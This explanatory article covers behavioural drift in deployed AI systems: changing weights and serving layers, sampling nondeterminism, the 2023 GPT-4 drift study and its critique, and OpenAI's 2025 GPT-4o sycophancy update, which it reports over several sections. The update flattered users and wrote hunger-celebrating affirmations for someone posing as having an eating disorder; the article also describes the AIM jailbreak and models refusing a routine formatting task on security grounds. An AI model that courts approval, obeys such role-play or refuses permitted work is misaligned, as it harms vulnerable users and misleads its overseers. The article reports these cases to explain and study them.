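# How AI system behaviour changes over time and after deployment

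## What can change in an AI system after release

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Its weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training and stay fixed unless the developer retrains or replaces the model. People usually use the model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the instructions, settings, tools, memory and servers around it. Any of these parts, including the model, can change after release, and the system may then respond differently to the same kind of question. Behavioural drift is the general term for a change over time in how a system behaves, whatever the cause.

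OpenAI's chat product, ChatGPT, has run on several models under the same name. In the first five months of 2026, it used at least three versions of OpenAI's fast "Instant" model. The third, GPT-5.5 Instant, became the default in May and gave more accurate and more personalised answers with fewer emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex.

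### The layers under one name

A new model is the easiest change to notice. The table lists it with the other layers that can change separately.

| Layer | What it is | Who controls it | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the model | The developer | A new model name, if the developer gives it one |
| Later training | More training of a released model, which produces new weights | The developer | Sometimes a release note |
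| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's messages | The provider, or the business that built the application | Usually nothing |
| Harness and effort settings | The software that wraps the model into a product, and the limits on how long the model reasons before it answers | Mostly the provider; users choose some settings | The label of a setting, but not what it stands for |
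| Routing | Rules that send a request to one model or another | The provider | Sometimes the name of the model that answered |
| Serving | The hardware, numerical software and safety filters that run the model | The provider or a cloud host | Almost nothing |
| Conversation and memory | Earlier messages, and stored notes about the user | The user and the system between them | The conversation in full, the memory in part |
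| Outside world | The facts, people and documents that requests concern | Nobody in particular | The events, though not their effect on the answers |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to models' training, system prompts and reasoning time. In October 2025 the company trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately, and released the updated model under the same name. On 22 January 2026 it changed the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make the model more conversational. Earlier, on 10 January, it had shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at the Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. That change also accidentally shortened reasoning at the Extended setting, so people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

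Routing is harder to track. In 2025 OpenAI used a router to move sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had selected. Since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking drop to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that they cannot select from the menu. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, existing conversations with them continued on newer models.

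Changes in the serving layer can alter a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model identifier, but the promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. If a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause. In September 2026, OpenAI had to fix a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers for the model. The bug had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and in its *Changelog* OpenAI advised customers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations.

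Providers therefore control most of the layers but promise little about them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) analysed 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of six firms that supply language models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable, though private contracts with large customers may be stricter. Two of the firms documented changes to how they serve an unchanged model. OpenAI adjusts its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Where firms disclosed changes, they did so on websites and not in the model's responses, so a customer who looks only at the responses has no way to notice. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model.

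### Three kinds of change

It helps to sort changes by cause. A change by update happens when a provider or operator alters the system, on purpose or by mistake. Examples include new weights, a rewritten system prompt, a shorter reasoning time and a bug fix. The accidental cut to the Extended setting was also a change by update.

An AI system's behaviour can change through use, without any action by the provider. As a conversation grows or the system stores notes about the user, its answers depend on more text, though its weights stay the same. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed language models, recommends keeping recent facts and user preferences in this kind of external memory, because an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining the model. It also warns that a memory store without rules for writing, expiry and deletion is "uncontrolled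 persistence".

The third kind of change comes from changes in the world. The system may stay the same while its inputs or the facts come to differ from its training data. Specialists call this dataset shift and divide it into several formal types. In fraud detection, a standard example, a model trained before the pandemic might perform poorly afterwards because people's shopping patterns had changed.

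That example comes from *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). The vocabulary can be confusing because "drift" can refer to a change in the world or a change in the system. In the entry, "model drift" means a loss of performance caused by changes in the world while the model stays the same. Facchini uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider serves the same model and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name.

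These kinds of change can also combine. When a user returns to an old conversation after the provider has retired the model that wrote the earlier replies, the new model continues from text and memories it did not produce. An assistant that looks up a supplier's return policy can make a mistake because the policy changed, because its copy of the document is out of date, or because an update altered how it reads the document.

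### What can shift

A system's refusals, tone, format, opinions or safety behaviour can change while its accuracy stays the same, although accuracy gets most of the attention. Developers often release updates with the stated aim of changing tone. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI revised GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

The side effects of an update are more troublesome than its intended changes. In June 2025, OpenAI released a new snapshot of its o4-mini model to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, which are more closely related to safety than to length.

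A change in output format can break a program that has to read the output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude versions on small programming tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. The models also differed in what they refused. Given a prompt with missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the structured file, while three newer models returned an empty one on security grounds. The researchers ran only a few tests, by hand, so the results show which kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. A score for overall correctness would have missed several of these failures.

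Judgements can change much more from one version to the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 95% of the papers and the later Opus 5.5 only 21%. Two versions of Google's Gemini were nearly as far apart, at 92% and 29%. The researchers then varied the instructions to see whether they or the model version explained the difference. When the models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 dropped to 12%. When a single line replaced the long system prompt, Opus 4.6 fell to 57%, while none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. Across these variations, each model moved by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79. The sample is small, but for this task the choice of version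 clearly mattered more than the instructions, although the instructions still affected the older model considerably.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, so two different answers are not enough to show drift. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If an unchanged model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 90% of the time, the chance of getting two different answers by asking twice is 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

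Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not remove all randomness in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the text.

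The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the model's two leading candidates for the next token are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can be enough to swap them.

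The order of addition can change from one request to the next because servers process requests in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. People often attribute the variation instead to the many cores of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) considers that explanation incomplete, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

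The number format also affects how much a model's predictions vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the predicted probability of the same token fluctuated several times more in BF16 than in FP16. Both are 16-bit formats, but BF16 is less precise.

Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size avoids these numerical differences, and with it all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, however, the laboratory's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. Customers of a commercial service cannot choose which software the provider runs, and with some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, they cannot set the temperature either.

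All this makes single observations hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. That may be the cause, but an unchanged model can also fail a test it passed the day before, because it writes the function afresh each time.

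### A simple measure of drift

Abbas and colleagues define drift between two consecutive versions of a system, t and t+1, as the share of requests whose outcome differs:

D(t, t+1) = Pr [ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request drawn from the mix that the system receives in practice, and gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces for it. The formula was meant for outcomes such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a human, but it also works when the outcome is simply "right" or "wrong".

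Suppose that both versions answer the same 100 questions:

| | Right in version t+1 | Wrong in version t+1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in version t | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong in version t | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after, so a report that gave only accuracy would show no change. But the outcome changed on 20 of the 100 questions, so drift is 20%. Ten of these went from wrong to right, and the other ten went from right to wrong. The latter are regressions, cases that the earlier version handled correctly and the later one does not. As percentages of all questions, the difference between the two groups is the change in accuracy, and their sum is drift. Drift is therefore at least as large as the change in accuracy, and can be far larger.

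A high value is not necessarily bad, since an update may mostly fix errors. The measure also misses some changes. In the table, the 20 questions that both versions got wrong count as stable, even if the second version's mistakes are new and more dangerous. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend pairing it with a separate score for correctness. The result also depends on the mix of requests, and easy questions may show hardly any drift where harder ones show a lot.

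The formula assumes that each version gives one outcome per request, but sampling can produce different outcomes from the same version, which adds noise to the measured drift. A null test estimates this noise by putting the same questions to the same version twice and counting how often the answers differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the answers differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. Against a baseline of 7%, a measured drift of 20% deserves attention and one of 8% probably does not, though only a statistical test can settle how much of the excess is chance.

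### Snapshots and floating names

Comparing versions of a model requires knowing which version produced each response. Developers who use a model through an API, the interface for programs, request it by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a single version that the provider intends to keep the same, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Others are floating names, which the provider can switch to a new version.

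OpenAI's "chat-latest" is a floating name for a model snapshot that "will be regularly updated", according to the company's *Chat Latest* page. OpenAI introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and updated the snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Between June and August, the name's meaning widened from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. A study that reports only "chat-latest, summer 2026" therefore does not identify which snapshot it tested.

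Developers can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or will move to newer ones. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date and looks like a pointer, but Anthropic keeps it on one fixed snapshot. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each release, after two weeks' notice by email, and says of its stable models only that they "usually don't change". Facchini documents that on 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

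Companies also retire snapshots. The notice periods in Facchini's sample ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where a company's promise could be compared with its practice, OpenAI and the French company Mistral each promised six months' notice and gave about three.

Even while a model snapshot remains available, it fixes only part of the system. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one pinned model on the same moral questions in June and again in August. One component of the bias had halved while a related component had not changed, so averaging the two would have obscured the change. The model used its reasoning step in 59% of runs in June, but in 100% in the configuration the researchers later recovered. No API setting let them control the serving layer. They recommend recording the date of every test alongside the model's name, and keeping a few fixed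 questions whose answers can reveal changes when the name stays the same.

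## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In July 2023, researchers at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, published the first widely noticed measurement of drift in a chatbot, which dated snapshots had made possible. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time. It reported that the March version of GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers, while the June version recognised only 2.4% of the same set.

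Many users already believed GPT-4 was getting worse, and the study seemed to confirm it. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was "getting dumber". James Zou, one of the study's researchers, told the magazine it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted the decline and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He said "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

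### How the study worked

OpenAI offered a March snapshot and a June snapshot of each model through its API. Chen and colleagues sent the same questions to all four snapshots, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The first version of their paper covered four tasks: a maths problem, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. A revised version covered seven tasks and changed the maths test. The table gives the revised results for GPT-4, with the two maths problems on separate rows.

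| Task | What the researchers counted | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
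| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Programming (50 problems) | Programs that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches with the right answer | About 25% | 27.4% |

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and every other whole number above 1 is composite. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

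For every task, the researchers also recorded response length and the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers. That share is the drift D(t, t+1) defined earlier, and here too it could be much larger than the change in accuracy. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

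GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers and from 30.6% to 48.2% on the happy numbers. On the Wikipedia questions it lost almost 9 points while GPT-4 gained more than 36. Even taken at face value, these results do not show a general decline.

### Refusals, opinions and instructions

To measure refusals, the researchers wrote 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of the questions in June than in March and gave less explanation when it refused. Its average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and a typical refusal in June was a one-line apology.

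The researchers then combined each question with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. This one, known as AIM, told the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. With this prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. If so, this part of the drift was an intended improvement, although users also got shorter explanations.

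The opinion questions came from US public polls. In March GPT-4 would pick an answer, such as that the United States would become less important in the world. In June it usually replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost all of the questions, but 27% of its answers changed between the versions. Repeated runs of the same version gave different answers to only 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. Few of the study's other results have a comparable check.

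Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's changes had a common cause, which was that the June version followed instructions less well. They tested this with simple instructions that require no special knowledge. When users asked the model not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. The June version could still remove quotation marks or add a comma after each word about as well as the March version, but its success rate when asked to do both was 24 percentage points lower.

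The most dramatic of these figures is less convincing. GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, but in the researchers' example the June version did use the brackets and failed because it capitalised the answer's first letter. The Wikipedia task also counts against a general decline in following instructions. GPT-4 did this task inside LangChain, a software framework that required responses in a particular format. In one case the March version found the right answer but ignored the format, so LangChain returned an error. At least part of the large gain in June probably came from following the format more closely.

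### A test with only one right answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in their newsletter, now named AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first maths test were prime. The correct answer was always "yes", so the test could not distinguish a model that could recognise primes from one that tended to answer "yes".

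Suppose that, without doing any arithmetic, one version of a model always answers "yes" when asked whether a number is prime, and the next version always answers "no".

| Test | Accuracy of the "yes" version | Accuracy of the "no" version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 50% | 50% |

The update looks like a total collapse on the primes and a perfect repair on the composites, while accuracy on the mixed test does not change. Drift is 100% in all three cases because every answer changed, but the models had no mathematical ability before or after the update.

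Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which the original experiment had not included. Each was the product of two primes and, like the original numbers, lay between 1,000 and 20,000. They left out any number with a prime factor below 30, so that a model could not find the answer from the last digit or another shortcut. On these numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

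Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the March version had been reasoning when it got the primes right. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, it listed the possible divisors up to 139, stated that none of them divided the number, and concluded that it was prime, without showing any division. They took this as an imitation of the method, though they allowed that the line between carrying out a procedure and pretending to is unclear. They would have been persuaded if it had written out the remainder for each divisor.

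Chen and colleagues later published another run on the same number in which the March version did write out a result for every divisor. In a sample of eight numbers that they checked by hand, it reached the right conclusion for seven. Its arithmetic was unreliable, though. It found a remainder when dividing 4,323 by 3, although the answer is exactly 1,441. The March version apparently did some real checking at least some of the time, but eight cases are too few to establish how often.

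Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the programming result. The researchers had asked for "the code only" and sent each response unchanged to the online judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In June, GPT-4 began to enclose its programs in formatting marks that make code easier to read in a chat window. The judge could not run responses that contained these marks, so even correct programs counted as failures. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the model.

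### What the revised version changed

Chen and colleagues answered both criticisms with new measurements. For programming, they removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. The March version of GPT-4 stayed at 52%, because it had added no extra text, and the June version rose from 10% to 70%. On the 50 problems, the June version wrote 35 correct programs and the March version 26. The difference is too small to prove that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but it doesn't support the idea that it had become worse. Users whose software expected bare code were still affected by the fall from 52% to 10%.

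The maths test originally contained only 500 primes, and a revised version added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June on the primes alone, and from 84.0% to 51.1% on the expanded set. Both June figures reflect the same behaviour. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers in the expanded set composite, so it was right about nearly every composite but only 2.4% of the primes. Its overall accuracy of 51.1% is close to the 50% that a model would score by always answering "composite".

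The March figure is harder to interpret. If that version again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84% overall. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it called nearly all composites prime. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that answers "composite" for numbers with those endings and "prime" for all others would get every prime and about 67% of the composites right, for an overall score of about 84%. The March version may have done more than this, but its score alone is not evidence that it did.

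The researchers used a chain-of-thought prompt, a request to reason step by step before answering. This raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version scored 51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it, because it skipped the steps. Its average response was 3.9 characters long, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change too. On the happy numbers, the June version also answered without showing any steps, usually saying that the range contained exactly one.

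### Capability and behaviour

The dispute depended on the difference between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do when given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does in response to the prompt it receives. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is very expensive. Developers then use fine-tuning, a shorter and cheaper stage that they repeat regularly, to train the model how to respond to users. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress what the model learned in pre-training. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's capabilities to stay much the same between March and June, while its behaviour could change a great deal. The argument is weaker for a new generation of models, which may come from new pre-training.

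A score on one prompt gives only a minimum for what a model can do. To show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, researchers would have had to try a range of prompts on each version and find that the June version did worse even with its best prompt. Chen and colleagues mostly used one prompt per task. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarised their position as "No evidence of capability degradation", and said that bringing out the same capability now took slightly different prompts. Their claim is about the evidence, so the June version may still have lost abilities that neither team tested.

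The finding that GPT-4's behaviour changed substantially still holds. The June version stopped writing out its steps, switched its usual answer to questions about prime numbers, declined most opinion questions and wrapped its code in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can harm users as much as a loss of ability. People spend time finding prompts that work, and an update can make those prompts useless. A program built on the API may break, and it is little help to the program's users that a different prompt would still get the right result.

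### Later studies of successive versions

ChatLog, a project mentioned by Chen and colleagues, automatically recorded ChatGPT's responses in 2023 and found much smaller changes, mostly below 5% on common benchmarks. The size of the measured change evidently depends a lot on the choice of task. Later studies have often looked at opinions and values, which have no answer key, so it is even easier to mistake a model's habitual way of answering for a judgement.

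*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* shows how this can happen in newer models. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" rejects a proposal, but it also chooses a particular word and a particular position in the list of options. The study varied these separately across 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models, measuring bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had an apparent bias of −0.91, almost entirely from a preference for the word "no" (−0.70) and for the option printed last (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed nearly unbiased at −0.08, but had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Two versions of a model could therefore give different yes-or-no answers without differing in their moral views. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, two other models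 that classified the responses agreed 99.3% of the time.

Political opinions have received the most attention. Chinese researchers gave several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test, a 62-question online quiz, and repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model, according to Euronews (2025). Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that the newer versions answered further to the right on both economic and social issues, though all of them remained on the libertarian left. Random variation is an unlikely explanation after so many repetitions, but a quiz cannot show whether the same shift would appear in ordinary conversations.

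For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI built a test of about 500 prompts that resemble real use. It found its models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The result of comparing two versions could therefore depend on the prompts used. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also tracked political bias across successive GPT versions and found that biases persisted but changed form.

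*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, which extends the question well beyond two OpenAI models. None of the outside studies of deployed models that the paper reviews, including those by Naser and by Chen and colleagues, states how small a change its methods could detect. Newer tests with error analysis try to fill this gap.

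*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that the values they expressed became more concentrated over time. The change was largest between GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-5. Some of this change may reflect better question-answering, since GPT-2 was not trained as a chat assistant and its scattered answers may not express any values. The direction of the shift differed between models, so the families were not simply converging on one set of values.

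Safety-related scores also change between model generations, so a score for one generation is poor evidence about the next. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five trust-related benchmarks. It used three versions of each benchmark's prompts, which guards against the dependence on a single prompt that weakened the 2023 study. The average change between generations was well above what the researchers would expect from chance, and remained so when they left out any one benchmark or family.

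Over a few weeks, most models change much less. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to rate the same political actions repeatedly over about 25 days. For every model, scores differed more between days than between two runs on the same day, probably because the researchers shuffled the order of the questions each day but kept it the same within a day. After 25 days, the ratings from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any single day, these models mostly differed from other models by more than that, 0.67 to 0.88 points. Mistral was the exception, as its drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system.

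## Updates that changed how GPT-4o and Grok treated users in 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter users and agree with them so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and likened the second to the report engineers write after a service outage, but for a fault in a chatbot's personality.

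OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a case Bloomberg reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into a single model and evaluates that model. In training, the model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers,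 and others reward answers that users like. What the model learns depends on how much each signal counts.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. A user who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer long before finding out whether the advice was good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model learning to exploit quirks in the people who rate it. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

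In its second account, OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that it believed the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frank response scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering response scores 6 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, and each of three adjustments lowers the primary signal's weight by 10 percentage points.

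| | Weight of the primary signal | Reward for the frank response | Reward for the flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| With any one adjustment | 80% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| With all three | 60% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If a developer tested each of the three adjustments alone, the frank response would score higher than the flattering one. With all three in place, the flattering response scores higher, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

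The real update also included new data and memory, which are not reward signals. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI did not publish the reward weights or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Why the checks missed it

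Three kinds of evidence bore on the decision to launch.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

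OpenAI's offline launch evaluations did not track sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but they were not part of its launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users, so they would not catch a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem but did not name it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but several testers were more concerned about the model's new tone and style.

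OpenAI weighed good scores and satisfied users against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on the flawed user ratings.

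### The rollback and what OpenAI changed

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, since a prompt change leaves the weights alone and takes effect quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, replacing the new weights with those of an earlier GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A rollback removes the sycophancy without anyone having to know its exact cause, but it also removes any improvements the update made.

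OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgements and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it had included too little information in the release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

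In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the new version with the one from 15 August and introduced new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. However, OpenAI still used users' preferences in training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router that chooses between GPT-5's faster and slower models trains continuously on preference rates, on when users switch models, and on measured correctness.

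### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, but many of GPT-4o's admirers saw the same change as a loss and protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI relented within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back as an older model that paying users could select.

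The protesters valued GPT-4o for different reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had named their version of the chatbot and wrote about its removal as a death. Others had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and building their work around it, much like the users whose prompts stopped working when GPT-4 changed in 2023.

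Many also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights and consent (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not clearly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights and consent. That sample is too small to be strong evidence, and a correlation in wording does not establish why people protested.

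Wu's later and much larger collection has 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
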